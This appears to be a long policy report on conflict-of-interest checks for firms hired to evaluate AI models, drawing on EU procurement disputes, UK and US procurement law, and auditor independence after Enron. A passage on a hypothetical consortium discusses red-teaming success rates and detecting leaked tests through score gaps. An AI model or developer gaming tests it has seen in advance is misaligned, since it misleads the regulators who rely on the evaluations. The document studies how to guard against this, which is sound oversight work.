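The European Commission hires outside experts to help judge applications to the European Defence Fund, which is due to spend about €8 billion on military research and development between 2021 and 2027. These experts work for a public body, but they have the same timing problem as AI evaluators because they sign up before they know whose work they will judge.

The European Commission asked experts to confirm that they had no conflict of interest in a survey, when they signed their contracts and again after they opened the applications. About 300 people had offered their services by the time the Commission described these checks to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. In the survey, 52 of them (about 17%) said that they had, or might have, a conflict. The Commission normally kept them on its list, because a conflict with one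 application need not affect the others.

In the 2021 and 2022 rounds, six evaluators raised a possible conflict when they opened the applications, and the Commission took them off the topics concerned. The number is small, and some of the six may also have answered yes in the survey, but these cases suggest that people notice ties more reliably when they can see the names of the companies involved. The Commission also appointed more experts than it needed or kept a reserve list, so it could remove someone without delaying the evaluation.

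The European Ombudsman's December 2024 *Decision on how the European Commission ensures that there are no conflicts* found that the Commission relied largely on what experts said about themselves and did not systematically ask about shares or family interests. The Ombudsman's staff inspected nine internal notes on declared conflicts and found a full assessment in only two. In all nine cases the Commission had removed the expert from at least the affected applications, so its decisions look reasonable. But someone who challenged one later would often have found no complete record of the reasons.

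The Commission had not yet audited any expert's declaration, and it kept no count of the people it had turned away at the first stage. Outsiders could not check for conflicts themselves, because the Fund does not publish its experts' names. O'Reilly closed the case without further inquiries but suggested a detailed declaration of interests and a standard template for assessing conflicts.

The Commission changed its practice in 2025. Anjinho (2025) noted in *Follow-up to the suggestions in the above-mentioned inquiry* that candidates would now have to list family links to the defence industry and direct investments in defence companies, and that the Commission would assess these early in the selection. Experts would also have to give reasons for a potential conflict, and the Commission would improve its IT system to record conflicts among people it excluded early. These records should make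 it possible to count early conflicts and compare how officials treated similar cases.

O'Reilly had encouraged checking declarations against outside sources, but Anjinho's letter does not mention any new routine for doing so. The European Commission's *Best Practices on Conflict of Interests* (2024), a working document dated nine days after O'Reilly's decision, recommends testing declarations with data-mining tools. There are few enough AI evaluators that an official could do much of this checking by hand.

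### The UK Procurement Act

The EU contract terms rely on the contractor to report a new conflict, but British buyers must keep checking for conflicts whether or not anyone reports one. According to the UK government's *Guidance on Conflicts of Interest* (2024), the Procurement Act 2023 requires a buyer to prepare a written conflicts assessment before it publishes the tender notice, and to review and revise it until the contract ends. The assessment records actual and potential conflicts and the steps taken to address them. If a reasonable person might wrongly suspect a conflict, the buyer must also record how it will show that none exists.

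When the buyer announces the tender, publishes the contract details or gives notice of a change to the contract, it must confirm publicly that it has prepared and revised the assessment. It does not have to publish the assessment, so outsiders may not learn what it found. The buyer must exclude a supplier if a conflict gives that supplier an unfair advantage that the buyer cannot remove, or if the supplier refuses to take the steps needed to remove it. The previous rules generally let the buyer decide whether to exclude the supplier.

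For AI testing, the Act's main limitation is that it covers only people who can influence the buyer's decisions, including ministers and outside consultants. If a British ministry hired Larkfield to help it choose which AI model to buy, the duty would cover Larkfield's income from Orrin. If a British regulator hired Larkfield to test Orrin's model for safety, the duty would cover the officials who chose Larkfield, but under the guidance's definition it would probably not cover Larkfield's ties to its clients.

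The guidance is still a useful model for evaluation contracts. It advises buyers to record the date of the next review and update the assessment when key staff change. It highlights the handover from the procurement team to the contract managers, because the managers may not know about promises the contractor made in its bid.

### A schedule for AI evaluation

The AI Office's safety contractors do their most complex tests on demand, so a firm that bid in 2025 could not have known which models it would be testing two years later. It could have truthfully declared no relevant conflict and then acquired one because the Office chose Orrin's model to test.

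The law now requires a conflict check each time the Commission appoints independent experts to evaluate a model under Article 92 of the AI Act. The final rules, in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), have applied since 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Each appointed expert must make a declaration of interest. The Commission must consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources, earlier evaluations for the Commission, and contracts with any AI provider over at least the previous 12 months. This minimum is shorter than the chatbot tender's three years, but the Commission may look further back.

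The regulation also lets the Commission appoint these experts through an ordinary tender. A contractor such as Brackley could therefore win its contract under budget law and face the stricter test later, if the Commission appointed it as an expert for a particular model.

AI providers may object to an expert by sending the Commission reasoned observations. Orrin knows what it has paid Larkfield, so it is well placed to spot an undeclared tie. But Orrin has far more reason to object to a public critic, or a tester with links to a rival, than to a firm that depends on its money, so the Commission cannot treat Orrin's silence as evidence that Larkfield is independent.

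For a contract that covers several models, the buyer could combine one check per contract with one per model, and add further checks whenever certain events occur:

| When | What the contractor reports | What the buyer does |
|---|---|---|
| Before award | Owners, investors, AI clients and each one's share of income | Decides whether any tie rules the firm out of the whole contract |
| When the buyer chooses a model | Ties to its provider, for everyone who will design, run or interpret the tests | Clears or replaces people before placing the order |
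| New AI client | The offer, before accepting it | Agrees, sets limits or gives the affected tests to another firm |
| Acquisition or new investor | The approach, once serious talks begin | Suspends access to private tests until it has assessed the deal |
| Staff move | A recruit's past AI employers; a tester's job talks with a provider | Reassigns the person |

Checking for conflicts before each test can reveal which model the AI Office plans to test. If the Office asks Larkfield whether it has ties to Orrin, Larkfield learns that Orrin's model is about to be tested, and Orrin might find out too. The contractor could avoid this by keeping a register of its ties to all the main AI providers and updating it every quarter. The Office could then consult the register without revealing its target, and ask individual testers to sign only after it had ruled out the obvious conflicts. The Office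 would also need a second firm or a reserve team, as the Defence Fund has, because checking for each model is of little use if nobody can replace a firm or tester with a conflict.

Existing contract terms support some of these triggers. EMSA's *General Conditions to the Purchase Order* require a contractor to report a change of ownership immediately. The Commission's 2025 terms do not, although their general duty to report conflicts would cover an AI provider buying the contractor. EMSA's clause applies only once ownership has changed. A buyer of AI tests would want to know earlier, given that Meta took its stake in Scale AI only four months after Scale had agreed to test models for the American institute. During ownership talks, confidentiality may stop a contractor from naming the other party, but the contractor could still tell the buyer of the tests that a potential conflict has arisen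 and stop work on the affected models.

The Commission's best-practice document recommends that new employees sign declarations too. In AI testing, recruits should sign before they see any private tests. Departures need a separate rule. Under the 2026 regulation, outside advisers who read the Commission's unredacted file on behalf of an AI provider must tell the Commission if they take a job with that provider, or with another company in the same markets, during the investigation or in the three years after it. The regulation sets no equivalent duty for the experts who test the provider's model, so the Commission would have to add one to their contracts.

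## Rejecting, restricting or accepting a bidder with a conflict

When a check finds that a bidder has a conflict of interest, the buyer can reject the bid, restrict what the firm does, or accept the bid as it stands. Only rejection keeps the firm away from the work altogether, but a rejected bidder can sue, so the buyer needs reasons that would satisfy a judge. EU officials have often cited this constraint when critics asked why they hired a firm with obvious interests in the outcome.

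### The legal test

The Commission can reject a bidder over a conflict only if the conflict is "real and not hypothetical", according to the European Ombudsman (2020), which cited the 2007 judgment in *Deloitte Business Advisory v Commission*. The Ombudsman also cited *Intrasoft International v Commission*, in which the court held that rejection is essential where no more appropriate remedy would protect equal treatment and transparency. A buyer therefore has to consider milder remedies before rejecting a bidder.

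A conflict is real if the tie exists and bears on the contract being awarded, even if it has not yet biased any work. Larkfield's contract with Orrin is a real conflict if the regulator wants Orrin's model tested. If Larkfield had only pitched for work at Orrin two years ago and heard nothing back, the conflict would be hypothetical.

Many AI cases fall between these two, because the regulator may sign the contract before choosing the models. Rejecting Larkfield at that stage would be hard to defend. The regulator could instead use the contract to bar Larkfield from working on any Orrin model, a restriction that would take effect only if the regulator chose one.

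### BlackRock and the banking study

The best-documented dispute began in July 2019, when the European Commission invited bids for a study of how banks and their supervisors could take account of environmental, social and governance (ESG) risks. One of the nine bids came from an arm of BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, which then managed $7.4 trillion. BlackRock asked for €280,000, or 51% of the Commission's €550,000 estimate. It won the contract under a scoring system that gave 70% of the marks to quality and 30% to price.

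Members of the European Parliament and civil society groups complained that BlackRock managed large investments in banks and fossil fuel companies, which new rules could affect. Commission officials defended the choice of BlackRock for the study at a meeting with the Ombudsman's staff, saying there were "no legally defendable grounds" for turning the firm down (European Ombudsman, 2020). They said that BlackRock invested other people's money across many sectors, that the study mostly gathered evidence, and that the firm would have little discretion over how it presented the findings. They added that the study would be only one of many the Commission used.

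Emily O'Reilly, then the Ombudsman, rejected most of this reasoning. BlackRock gains when its clients' investments do well, so it had a stake in the rules even though the money belonged to others. It also had some discretion over how it summarised its findings and could propose participants for two workshops. She distinguished the interest any bidder has in impressing the Commission and winning more work from a financial interest in the market the study might affect. BlackRock was the only large investment manager among the nine bidders. The same distinction separates an AI evaluator that hopes the regulator will hire it again from one that earns 40% of its income from the company under test.

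Because the price was low, the Commission also asked whether BlackRock received state aid, whether it complied with environmental, social and labour law, and whether it charged other public clients similar prices. The answers could explain how BlackRock could afford to charge so little, but not why it would want to. O'Reilly thought that BlackRock might have accepted a low fee in return for influence and an inside view of policymaking. Commission officials said that they should not speculate about motives, and that BlackRock's bid would have won even at a much higher price.

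A buyer can avoid guessing at motives by asking what the winner will get besides the fee. In AI testing, the winner also sees the regulator's private tests and thresholds, which could be worth far more to Orrin than the contract. If a firm that depends on Orrin bids half price, the regulator has good reason to ask more questions, although a nonprofit with large grants could offer the same price for innocent reasons.

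BlackRock also promised an information barrier, under which the project team would work apart from the investment business and information from the study would not reach the rest of the company. No other bidder described its safeguards in as much detail, so the Commission counted the barrier as a strength of the bid, though not a decisive one. This gave BlackRock credit for managing a problem that most of its rivals had to a much smaller degree. A buyer should consider a barrier when deciding whether a conflict is tolerable, but should not award extra quality marks for it.

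O'Reilly doubted that the barrier would solve the problem. It might stop investment managers from seeing the study's data, but the people writing the study would still know what was good for BlackRock, and staff might move between the two sides. The complainants pointed to BlackRock's contract with the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which allowed certain senior executives to see confidential information from one side of a similar barrier while working on the other.

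In November 2020 O'Reilly found no maladministration. She concluded that the Commission should have been more rigorous but that the EU's financial rules were too vague to help staff in such a case. She asked the Commission to write clearer guidelines and consider changing the law.

Her decision leaves open how strong an interest must be to create a real conflict. O'Reilly wrote that a financial interest in the affected market "could be sufficient". If courts applied this reading to AI testing, almost any evaluator with AI companies as clients might be found to have a conflict, because one provider's test results can influence how regulators treat the others. A workable reading would consider only the tasks in the contract and treat testing a client's direct competitor as a lesser conflict than testing the client.

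### The merger study

Fifteen months after the BlackRock decision, the Commission awarded another contract that drew the same complaint. The European Ombudsman's *Decision on how the European Commission dealt with concerns* (2023) describes the contract, which was for a study of the Commission's own merger decisions. When the Commission decides whether two companies may merge, it must forecast whether new competitors will enter the market and whether imports will grow. The study was meant to check whether past forecasts had been right, so that the Commission could improve its enforcement.

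A consultancy specialising in competition law won the contract in February 2022. It had prepared merger requests for large multinational companies, which had an interest in how strictly the Commission would judge future mergers. A civil society group objected, and the Commission replied that it had put safeguards in place. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry in June 2023. The Commission then terminated the contract with effect from 28 August because people might perceive the study as biased.

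The Commission's reason for ending the contract would probably not have justified rejecting the bid, because a perceived conflict is weaker grounds for rejection than a real one and the Commission had already judged its safeguards sufficient. But the study's value depended on people believing it, and 18 months into the contract the Commission evidently thought they would not. O'Reilly closed the case because the contract was over, without deciding whether the safeguards had been adequate.

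A regulator that tests AI models could lose more. If it restricted a model from one of Orrin's competitors based on a conflicted firm's report, the competitor would look for ties between the firm and Orrin, and might challenge the restriction even if the testing was sound. The regulator could repeat the tests with another firm, but by then the model might have been off the market for months. It is therefore worth asking, before the contract is awarded, whether the buyer would be comfortable defending its choice of contractor in public.

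### The consultants behind the AI Code of Practice

The third dispute concerned the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary code that now governs much external evaluation. Thirteen experts appointed by the Commission drafted it, and the AI Office hired consultants to support the process. Bertuzzi (2024) had reported the plan to hire them in *EU AI Office delegates codes of practice for AI models*, published in July 2024. The contract went to the French consultancy Wavestone, the Italian consultancy Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a think tank in Brussels.

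In April 2025 the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl published an investigation into the drafting. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* lists ties between all three contractors and companies that develop general-purpose models:

| Contractor | Tie to AI providers |
|---|---|
| Wavestone | Microsoft chose it in 2023 to help French companies adopt its Copilot assistant, and gave it a partner award in late 2024; it also worked with Google Cloud and Amazon's cloud business |
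| Intellera | Accenture, which bought it in April 2024, described itself as a key partner of Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and NVIDIA |
| CEPS | Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google, Meta and Microsoft were corporate members, at €15,000 to €30,000 a year each, which gave them input on its research priorities |

These ties differ in strength. Wavestone had a direct commercial interest in companies adopting Microsoft's product. Intellera's tie came through its new owner, which bought it after the Commission had signed the 2022 framework contract used to order the work. A check made only in 2022 would have missed that tie. The five members of CEPS would have paid it between €75,000 and €150,000 a year in total, which may or may not be a large share of its budget.

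How much the ties matter also depends on what the contractors did. Insiders told the campaigners that the contractors managed relations with participants, handled communications, prepared meetings, and reviewed or summarised written comments that fed into the drafting. A consultant has little chance to favour Microsoft when booking a meeting, but can easily do so when reducing hundreds of comments to a few pages, by describing one side's objections in detail and the other side's in a sentence. The Commission could have given the summarising to its own staff and left the rest of the contract unchanged.

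Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, was more cautious than the campaigners who consulted him. He said the ties did not automatically amount to a conflict of interest and the Commission had wide discretion to hire consultants. He thought the arrangement was not illegal but might be politically problematic. The important questions for him were whether the consortium had declared its ties and whether the Commission had accepted or independently checked them. Neither is publicly known. Wavestone cited its customers' privacy when asked about its tasks and did not answer questions about conflicts. The other two did not respond.

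The two groups said they would file a complaint with the Ombudsman on 4 June 2025. The complaint focused on Wavestone and Intellera, according to Kroet's *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*. Under the tender, the firms involved "must not be subject to conflicting interests which may negatively affect the contract performance", and the groups argued that the Commission should have rejected any consultancy with a commercial stake.

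The Commission's main public response came before the complaint and addressed a different finding of the investigation, that AI companies attended special workshops with the experts who led the drafting while other participants had much less access. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, said that "no one received any 'structural favouring'" and that everyone had the same opportunity to take part (Kroet, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, 2025). He did not address the consultancies. In June the groups said that the Commission had not answered their follow-up questions (Table.Media, *GPAI Code of Conduct*, 2025).

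No outcome of the complaint appears to be public. The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role* describes the three ongoing inquiries about AI that Teresa Anjinho, O'Reilly's successor, listed in May 2026. They concern the drafting of technical standards, the use of AI by experts who assess funding bids, and possible gaps between the AI Act and the Code. None concerns the consultants' ties, so Anjinho may have closed the complaint by then or never opened an inquiry into it. The Code had already been finished for a long time, so a finding against the Commission could not have changed who helped to prepare it.

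### The 2022 guidance and the 2024 regulation

The Commission changed its internal procurement guidance in August 2022, between the award of the merger study and its termination. The European Ombudsman inspected the new version, which defines professional conflicting interests and gives examples, including one related to the BlackRock case. It sets out the conditions for rejecting a bidder, when staff should assess conflicts, and the possible consequences. Staff may ask particular bidders for more information, and they must decide whether any safeguards in a bid are adequate.

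The power to question particular bidders addresses a concern that Commission officials raised in the BlackRock case, that tailored questions would treat bidders unequally. O'Reilly replied that equal treatment does not excuse the Commission from examining risks that apply to only some of them. Under the new guidance, a buyer could ask Larkfield what share of its income comes from Orrin without sending the same question to a university that has no AI clients.

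O'Reilly welcomed the changes but said their effect would depend on whether the staff who assess bids think critically. Outsiders can rarely check whether they do. When the Commission ordered support for the AI Code two years later, it asked the contractors whether they had a conflict of interest, according to Corporate Europe Observatory, but their answers are still not public.

The 2018 Financial Regulation told the Commission to verify before an award that the bidder had no conflicts that might harm the contract, but explained such conflicts only briefly, in its preamble. The Commission then proposed an explicit ground for rejection and a duty on bidders to declare that they had no professional conflicting interests. The version that took effect at the end of September 2024 contains the duty to declare, and Corporate Europe Observatory quotes it as requiring rejection where a conflicting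 interest puts independent performance at risk. The older version may have governed the award to consultants for the Code, since news of the plan to hire them dates from July 2024.

The new wording gives officials a firmer basis for rejecting a firm, because the law now refers to a risk to independence. The law still does not specify how large a client has to be, how long ago a relationship must have ended, or which safeguards are sufficient. A buyer can fill these gaps in its tender documents, as the Commission did in its chatbot contract by presuming that recent work with large platforms creates a conflict. Bidders then know the rule in advance, and the buyer does not have to justify a new one after seeing who has bid.

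Disputes have continued since the reforms. In July 2026 Transparency International EU and four other groups complained to the Commission's energy department about the consultancy Guidehouse. Engelbrecht-Bogdanov (2026), in *Transparency International EU submits conflict-of-interest complaint to European Commission*, writes that Guidehouse worked on an auction for the European Hydrogen Bank, which supports renewable hydrogen, from October 2024 to July 2025. The groups say that throughout that time it was also working with an alliance of gas storage operators and fossil fuel companies that promotes hydrogen storage. They asked the department to explain how it had checked the firm's relationships and to review all of the department's contracts with Guidehouse.

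The Commission is introducing better checks for its own experts. Its system for the European Defence Fund will be able to search automatically for conflicts that experts have not declared, according to the European Ombudsman's *Annual Report 2025*. A similar search of press releases, company registers and partner awards would have quickly found Wavestone's tie to Microsoft.

### Organisational conflicts in US procurement

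American officials sort firms' conflicts, which they call organisational conflicts of interest, by how they cause harm. The Government Accountability Office, which hears protests from losing bidders, set out three categories in a 1995 case brought by Aetna Government Health Plans, and officials and courts still use them.

| Kind of conflict | How it arises | Example in AI testing | Usual remedy |
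|---|---|---|---|
| Biased ground rules | A firm helps to write the requirements for a contract that it could win | Larkfield drafts the regulator's testing requirements, then bids to run the tests | Keep the firm out of the later competition |
| Impaired objectivity | A firm's judgement under one contract could affect its other business | Larkfield tests Orrin's model | Give the affected work to someone else |
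| Unequal access to information | A firm's government work gives it non-public information that helps it to compete | Larkfield sees rival evaluators' prices while advising the regulator, then bids against them | An information barrier, or the release of the information to all bidders |

The Government Accountability Office has explained why the remedies are not interchangeable. An information barrier can keep a firm's sales staff from seeing a competitor's prices, but it does almost nothing to prevent impaired objectivity, because the testers already know who their employer's big customers are. O'Reilly raised a similar objection to BlackRock's barrier, and a European buyer that used the American categories might have spotted the problem earlier.

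The EU's professional conflicting interests correspond most closely to the American category of impaired objectivity. Biased ground rules fall under a separate ground for rejection, which covers bidders that helped to prepare the tender documents if this distorts competition and nothing else can remedy it. The preamble to the 2018 regulation, which the European Ombudsman quoted in the BlackRock decision, treats an attempt to obtain confidential information as grave professional misconduct. These provisions don't cover a firm that learned something useful through legitimate earlier work. The American category on information does, and the situation is common in AI testing. For example, experts from evaluation organisations advised the AI Office in July 2026 on how to score evaluators, and they may have learned more about its thinking than firms that were not there.

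American buyers also need more than suspicion to reject a bidder, because courts require hard facts that show a conflict. Before withholding a contract, an official traditionally has to tell the firm why and give it a chance to respond, and should reject it only if nobody can avoid or reduce the conflict. American law has also let an agency waive the rules in writing when that serves the government's interest. A waiver is more candid than a weak safeguard, because an official has to admit that the conflict remains and accept responsibility for it. EU buyers have no obvious equivalent, which may tempt them to describe a doubtful safeguard as adequate.

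The detailed American rules are changing. In December 2022 Congress ordered regulators to update the definitions and examples of all three kinds of conflict, and to let officials consider professional standards that already bind a bidder. Regulators proposed a rule in January 2025. That April President Trump ordered a rewrite of the whole Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for federal purchases, and agencies began adopting revised text in stages. Bidders should therefore rely on the conflict clause in each tender. Considering professional standards could favour accountants over AI evaluators, because accountants can lose their licences for breaking independence rules, while an evaluator that ignores AEF-1 mainly risks its reputation.

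### One consortium and four possible responses

Suppose a regulator that applies EU budget law offers €2 million for testing eight models over three years, two of which are Orrin's. Four firms bid together. Brackley would manage the project, Larkfield would do the red-teaming, and Dunmore and Averill would supply biology expertise and testing software. Only Larkfield has AI providers as clients, and it still sells red-teaming to Orrin for €3 million a year. The conflict is real, because the contract already names Orrin's models. The regulator must decide whether anything short of rejection would resolve the conflict.

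It could bar Larkfield from working on Orrin's two models and have the other three firms test them. This recusal would stop Larkfield from judging its main customer, with little loss if the other firms have the skills. But Larkfield could still influence the results if it helped write the tests or set the thresholds that its partners apply to Orrin. It would also test Orrin's competitors, and a harsh report on one of them might please Orrin. Brackley may want to bid with Larkfield again and so hesitate to publish something that costs Larkfield €3 million a year.

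The regulator could deal with the first problem by having Dunmore and Averill set the thresholds for all eight models. It could check for the second by having its own staff try to reproduce a sample of Larkfield's findings against the competitors. The third is harder to remove, but the regulator could require the testers of Orrin's models to report to it directly, without sending drafts through the consortium.

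Before awarding the contract, the regulator could best test whether recusal would work by running a trial. It could ask the three remaining firms to attack an older model with, say, ten known weaknesses. If they found eight, they could probably replace Larkfield. If they found three, recusal would leave the regulator with independent tests that missed most of the problems. During the contract, the regulator could check access logs, document histories and meeting records to confirm that nobody from Larkfield had been involved in the Orrin work.

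An information barrier addresses a different risk, that Larkfield staff who serve Orrin could learn the regulator's private tests and pass them on. It would give the teams serving the regulator and Orrin separate staff, storage and managers. Larkfield would also have to stop testers from moving between the teams and make sure that no director could see both teams' work. The barrier would not make Larkfield's testers any more willing to criticise Orrin, so the regulator should use it alongside recusal.

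BlackRock's own legal and compliance department tested its barrier, as did internal and external auditors. The regulator should choose the auditor and give it access to the logs, the list of people above the barrier and the bonus rules. It could also check the test results for signs of a leak. Averill could write a reserve set of equally difficult tests that Larkfield never saw. If Orrin's next model scored 80% on the tests that Larkfield knew and 55% on the reserve set, while other companies' models scored about the same on both, that would strongly suggest that Orrin had seen the first set, but it wouldn't show who had leaked it. Equal scores would be reassuring but wouldn't rule out a leak, because Orrin might have learned only the thresholds.

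The regulator could instead let Larkfield test Orrin's models and could pay a second evaluator, with no ties to Orrin, to repeat the work. If red-teaming costs €80,000 a model, repeating it for Orrin's two models would cost €160,000, or 8% of the contract. Both teams should use the same version of the model and the same budget, and neither should see the other's results until both have submitted.

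The comparison is informative only if each team makes enough attempts. Suppose Larkfield gets past Orrin's safeguards in nine of 50 attempts and the second evaluator in 13 of 50. If the two teams were equally effective, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in three. A gap as large as nine against 20 would arise by chance only about twice in 100 times. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 18% and 26%, each team would need about 420 attempts. These figures assume that attempts are independent, which is optimistic when the same tester keeps refining one idea.

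Even a large gap might only show that the second evaluator is better at red-teaming. To separate skill from leniency, both teams should also test a model from a company that neither works for. If Larkfield succeeds 18 times out of 50 there and the second evaluator 20 times, they are about equally skilled, and Larkfield's nine successes against Orrin become suspicious. If Larkfield trails by the same margin on both models, it is probably less skilled. The check would also deter leniency, because Larkfield would know that someone else was going to look for what it missed.

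Rejection would remove Larkfield's influence, but it would also remove the other three firms, because a consortium normally cannot drop a member to resolve this kind of conflict once the deadline has passed. Before rejecting the consortium, the regulator therefore has to compare it with the next-best bidder. If that bidder has no AI clients but found only two of the ten weaknesses in the same trial, the regulator would avoid a manageable conflict by hiring an evaluator whose lack of skill it could not make up for. The next bidder may also have ties that nobody has examined yet.

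In this case, recusal with a barrier is the most defensible choice if the other three firms pass the trial. If they fail, the regulator could hire a second evaluator for Orrin's models and keep Larkfield for the other six. It should reject the bid if the consortium refuses to disclose what Larkfield earns from Orrin, or if no independent firm can test Orrin's models properly under the contract.

Rejection would be much easier to justify if six of the eight models were Orrin's, because recusal would leave Larkfield with almost nothing to do and the regulator would be paying for a consortium without its main red-teamer. If Larkfield had instead done a single two-week job for Orrin four years ago, and none of the people involved still worked there, the regulator could accept the bid without restrictions and record why.

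## Conflict rules for financial auditors

Listed companies choose and pay the firms that audit their accounts, much as AI providers choose and pay most of their evaluators. The investors who rely on the audit are not party to the contract. Legislators in the United States and Europe have mostly kept this arrangement and tried to limit the damage it can do by restricting what else auditors may sell, how long they may stay and where their staff may go next.

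### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Enron, a Texas energy company, went bankrupt in December 2001 after hiding debts and losses in off-the-books partnerships. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, had approved its accounts. Enron paid Andersen $25 million for its 2000 audit and $27 million for other work that year. Andersen had also taken over part of Enron's internal auditing, so it was relying on checks that its own staff had helped carry out.

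Enron supplied only about 0.6% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so a limit of 10% or 15% on income from one client would not have caught the problem. The pressure fell on the Houston partners whose careers depended on Enron. In February 2001 Andersen partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client and decided to do so. According to an internal email that congressional investigators later released, they thought its fees could reach $100 million a year. Soon afterwards Andersen took Carl Bass off Enron matters after Enron complained about him. Bass, an in-house accounting specialist, had objected to some of Enron's methods.

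The consulting fees gave Enron more leverage over Andersen, but Enron could probably have applied similar pressure by threatening to move the audit alone. Andersen's own conduct after the collapse destroyed the firm. A jury convicted it in 2002 of obstructing justice by shredding documents. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but Andersen had stopped auditing public companies long before then.

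### The American and European limits

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002. The Act moved decisions about the hiring, pay and supervision of a company's auditor from managers to the audit committee, a group of directors who must be independent of management. The company still pays the auditor. The EU's Regulation 537/2014, which took effect in June 2016, covers listed companies, banks and insurers. The table also includes some limits from the detailed rules of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, and from the EU's separate audit directive.

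| Limit | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Other services to an audit client | Eight named kinds banned, including bookkeeping, valuation, internal audit and the design of financial systems; the audit committee approves the rest in advance | A similar list of banned services, which also covers much tax work |
| Fees from permitted services | No cap | 70% of the average audit fee over the past three years |
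| Dependence on one client | No fixed percentage in the Act | Above 15% of the firm's fees three years running, the audit committee must review the position; it can then keep the firm for at most two more years |
| Rotation of partners | Lead and reviewing partners leave after five years, for five years | Key partners leave after seven years, for three years |
| Rotation of firms | None | After 10 years, for four years; countries can allow up to 20 years after a public tender, or 24 with joint auditors |
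| Jobs at the client | The firm cannot audit a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on its audit in the year before | Key partners wait two years before taking a senior post |

The bans on both sides mainly stop auditors from checking their own work, so they apply even when the fee is small. Under a similar rule, Larkfield could not design Orrin's filters and then audit them, but it could sell Orrin an unrelated training course if Orrin's independent directors agreed.

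The European cap instead limits how much an auditor can earn from other permitted work. If Orrin had paid Larkfield €1.0 million, €1.2 million and €1.4 million for audits over three years, the average would be €1.2 million, and Larkfield could earn at most €840,000 from such work in the following year. The cap applies only after an auditor has sold these services for three years in a row. Because it rises with the audit fee, a company could buy more consulting from its auditor by paying more for the audit. The 15% rule would be harder on Larkfield, which gets 40% of its income from Orrin.

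The SEC also regulates how audit firms pay individual partners, which limits on a firm's income cannot address. A partner is not independent if the firm pays them for selling other services to a company they audit. AI evaluators could easily adopt this rule, which would protect testers whose managers hope to turn a good relationship with the company into a larger contract.

### The auditor's written statement

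The Sarbanes-Oxley Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which supervises the auditors of public companies under the SEC. Rule 3526, in the PCAOB's *Section 3. Auditing and Related Professional Practice Standards*, requires an audit firm to describe in writing every relationship with the company, or with the people who oversee its financial reporting, that "may reasonably be thought to bear on independence". The firm must do this before it accepts a new client and at least once a year after that. Each time, it must discuss the possible effects with the audit committee and keep a record of the discussion. The yearly statement must also affirm that the firm is independent on that date.

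This order is better than a form on which the signer ticks "no conflict", because the directors see the relationships and can judge them for themselves. The firm still chooses what to list, but it has to consider what a reasonable outsider would think relevant, which would make it hard to leave out a job offer to the lead auditor.

Another rule requires auditors to be independent throughout the "audit and professional engagement period", which includes both the period that the accounts cover and the time spent auditing them. A firm that agrees in October to audit that calendar year's accounts must generally have been independent since January. The nearest equivalent for AI evaluators would require independence from the time the provider began developing the model. An evaluator that had helped with the model's early safety training would then not qualify as independent, even if that work ended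 before anyone asked it to evaluate the model.

The PCAOB's rules also cover services to individuals. With some exceptions, an audit firm may not provide tax services to an executive who can influence the client's accounts. AI rules mostly cover contracts between organisations, so an evaluator that privately advised the head of a provider's safety team might not have to disclose that work.

Auditors sometimes break an independence rule and continue the audit. WilmerHale's *PCAOB Offers Guidance on Communications to Audit Committees Related to Independence* (2019) describes staff guidance for cases in which the audit firm and the audit committee each decide that the engagement can continue. This gives firms a reason to disclose small breaches, since they won't necessarily lose the client. But both sides want to avoid changing auditors midyear, so neither judges breaches very strictly.

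The statement goes to the directors, and investors do not see it. However, American companies must publish what they pay their auditors each year for audits, related work, tax and everything else, so anyone can calculate how much an auditor earns from consulting for a client it audits. Outsiders can rarely do this for an AI evaluator.

### Inspection by a public body

PCAOB inspectors review a sample of each firm's audits and report what they find. Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year* (2025) explains that firms auditing more than 100 public companies are inspected every year and smaller firms every three years. The inspection reports list audits in which the firm lacked enough evidence for its opinion separately from other breaches, including breaches of the independence rules. In its report on Deloitte, the PCAOB (2026) cautions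 that an independence finding does not necessarily mean the firm failed to be objective.

The law bars the board from publishing criticisms of a firm's quality control unless the firm fails to address them within 12 months, as the PCAOB (2026) explains in its report on KPMG. This gives firms a strong reason to fix their faults quickly, but investors learn of those faults a year later or not at all.

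Phillip Lamoreaux's 2016 study *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* offers good evidence that inspection changes auditors' behaviour. Some foreign governments had refused to admit American inspectors, so Lamoreaux could compare auditors of US-listed foreign companies who faced inspection with those who did not. The auditors who could be inspected were more likely to warn that a client might not survive and to report serious weaknesses in its controls. Countries that refuse inspectors may differ in other ways, but the comparison is closer to an experiment than most research on auditors.

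Recent inspection results are harder to interpret. *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* (Flook, 2026) reports that inspectors found serious deficiencies in 8% of the audits they reviewed at the four largest firms in 2025, down from 20% in 2024 and 26% in 2023. The rates were 34% at BDO and 33% at Grant Thornton, the next two firms. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be* (2026) estimates a one-in-14,000 chance that the latest drop was due to chance alone. Auditors may have improved, or the inspectors may have changed their methods or become more lenient.

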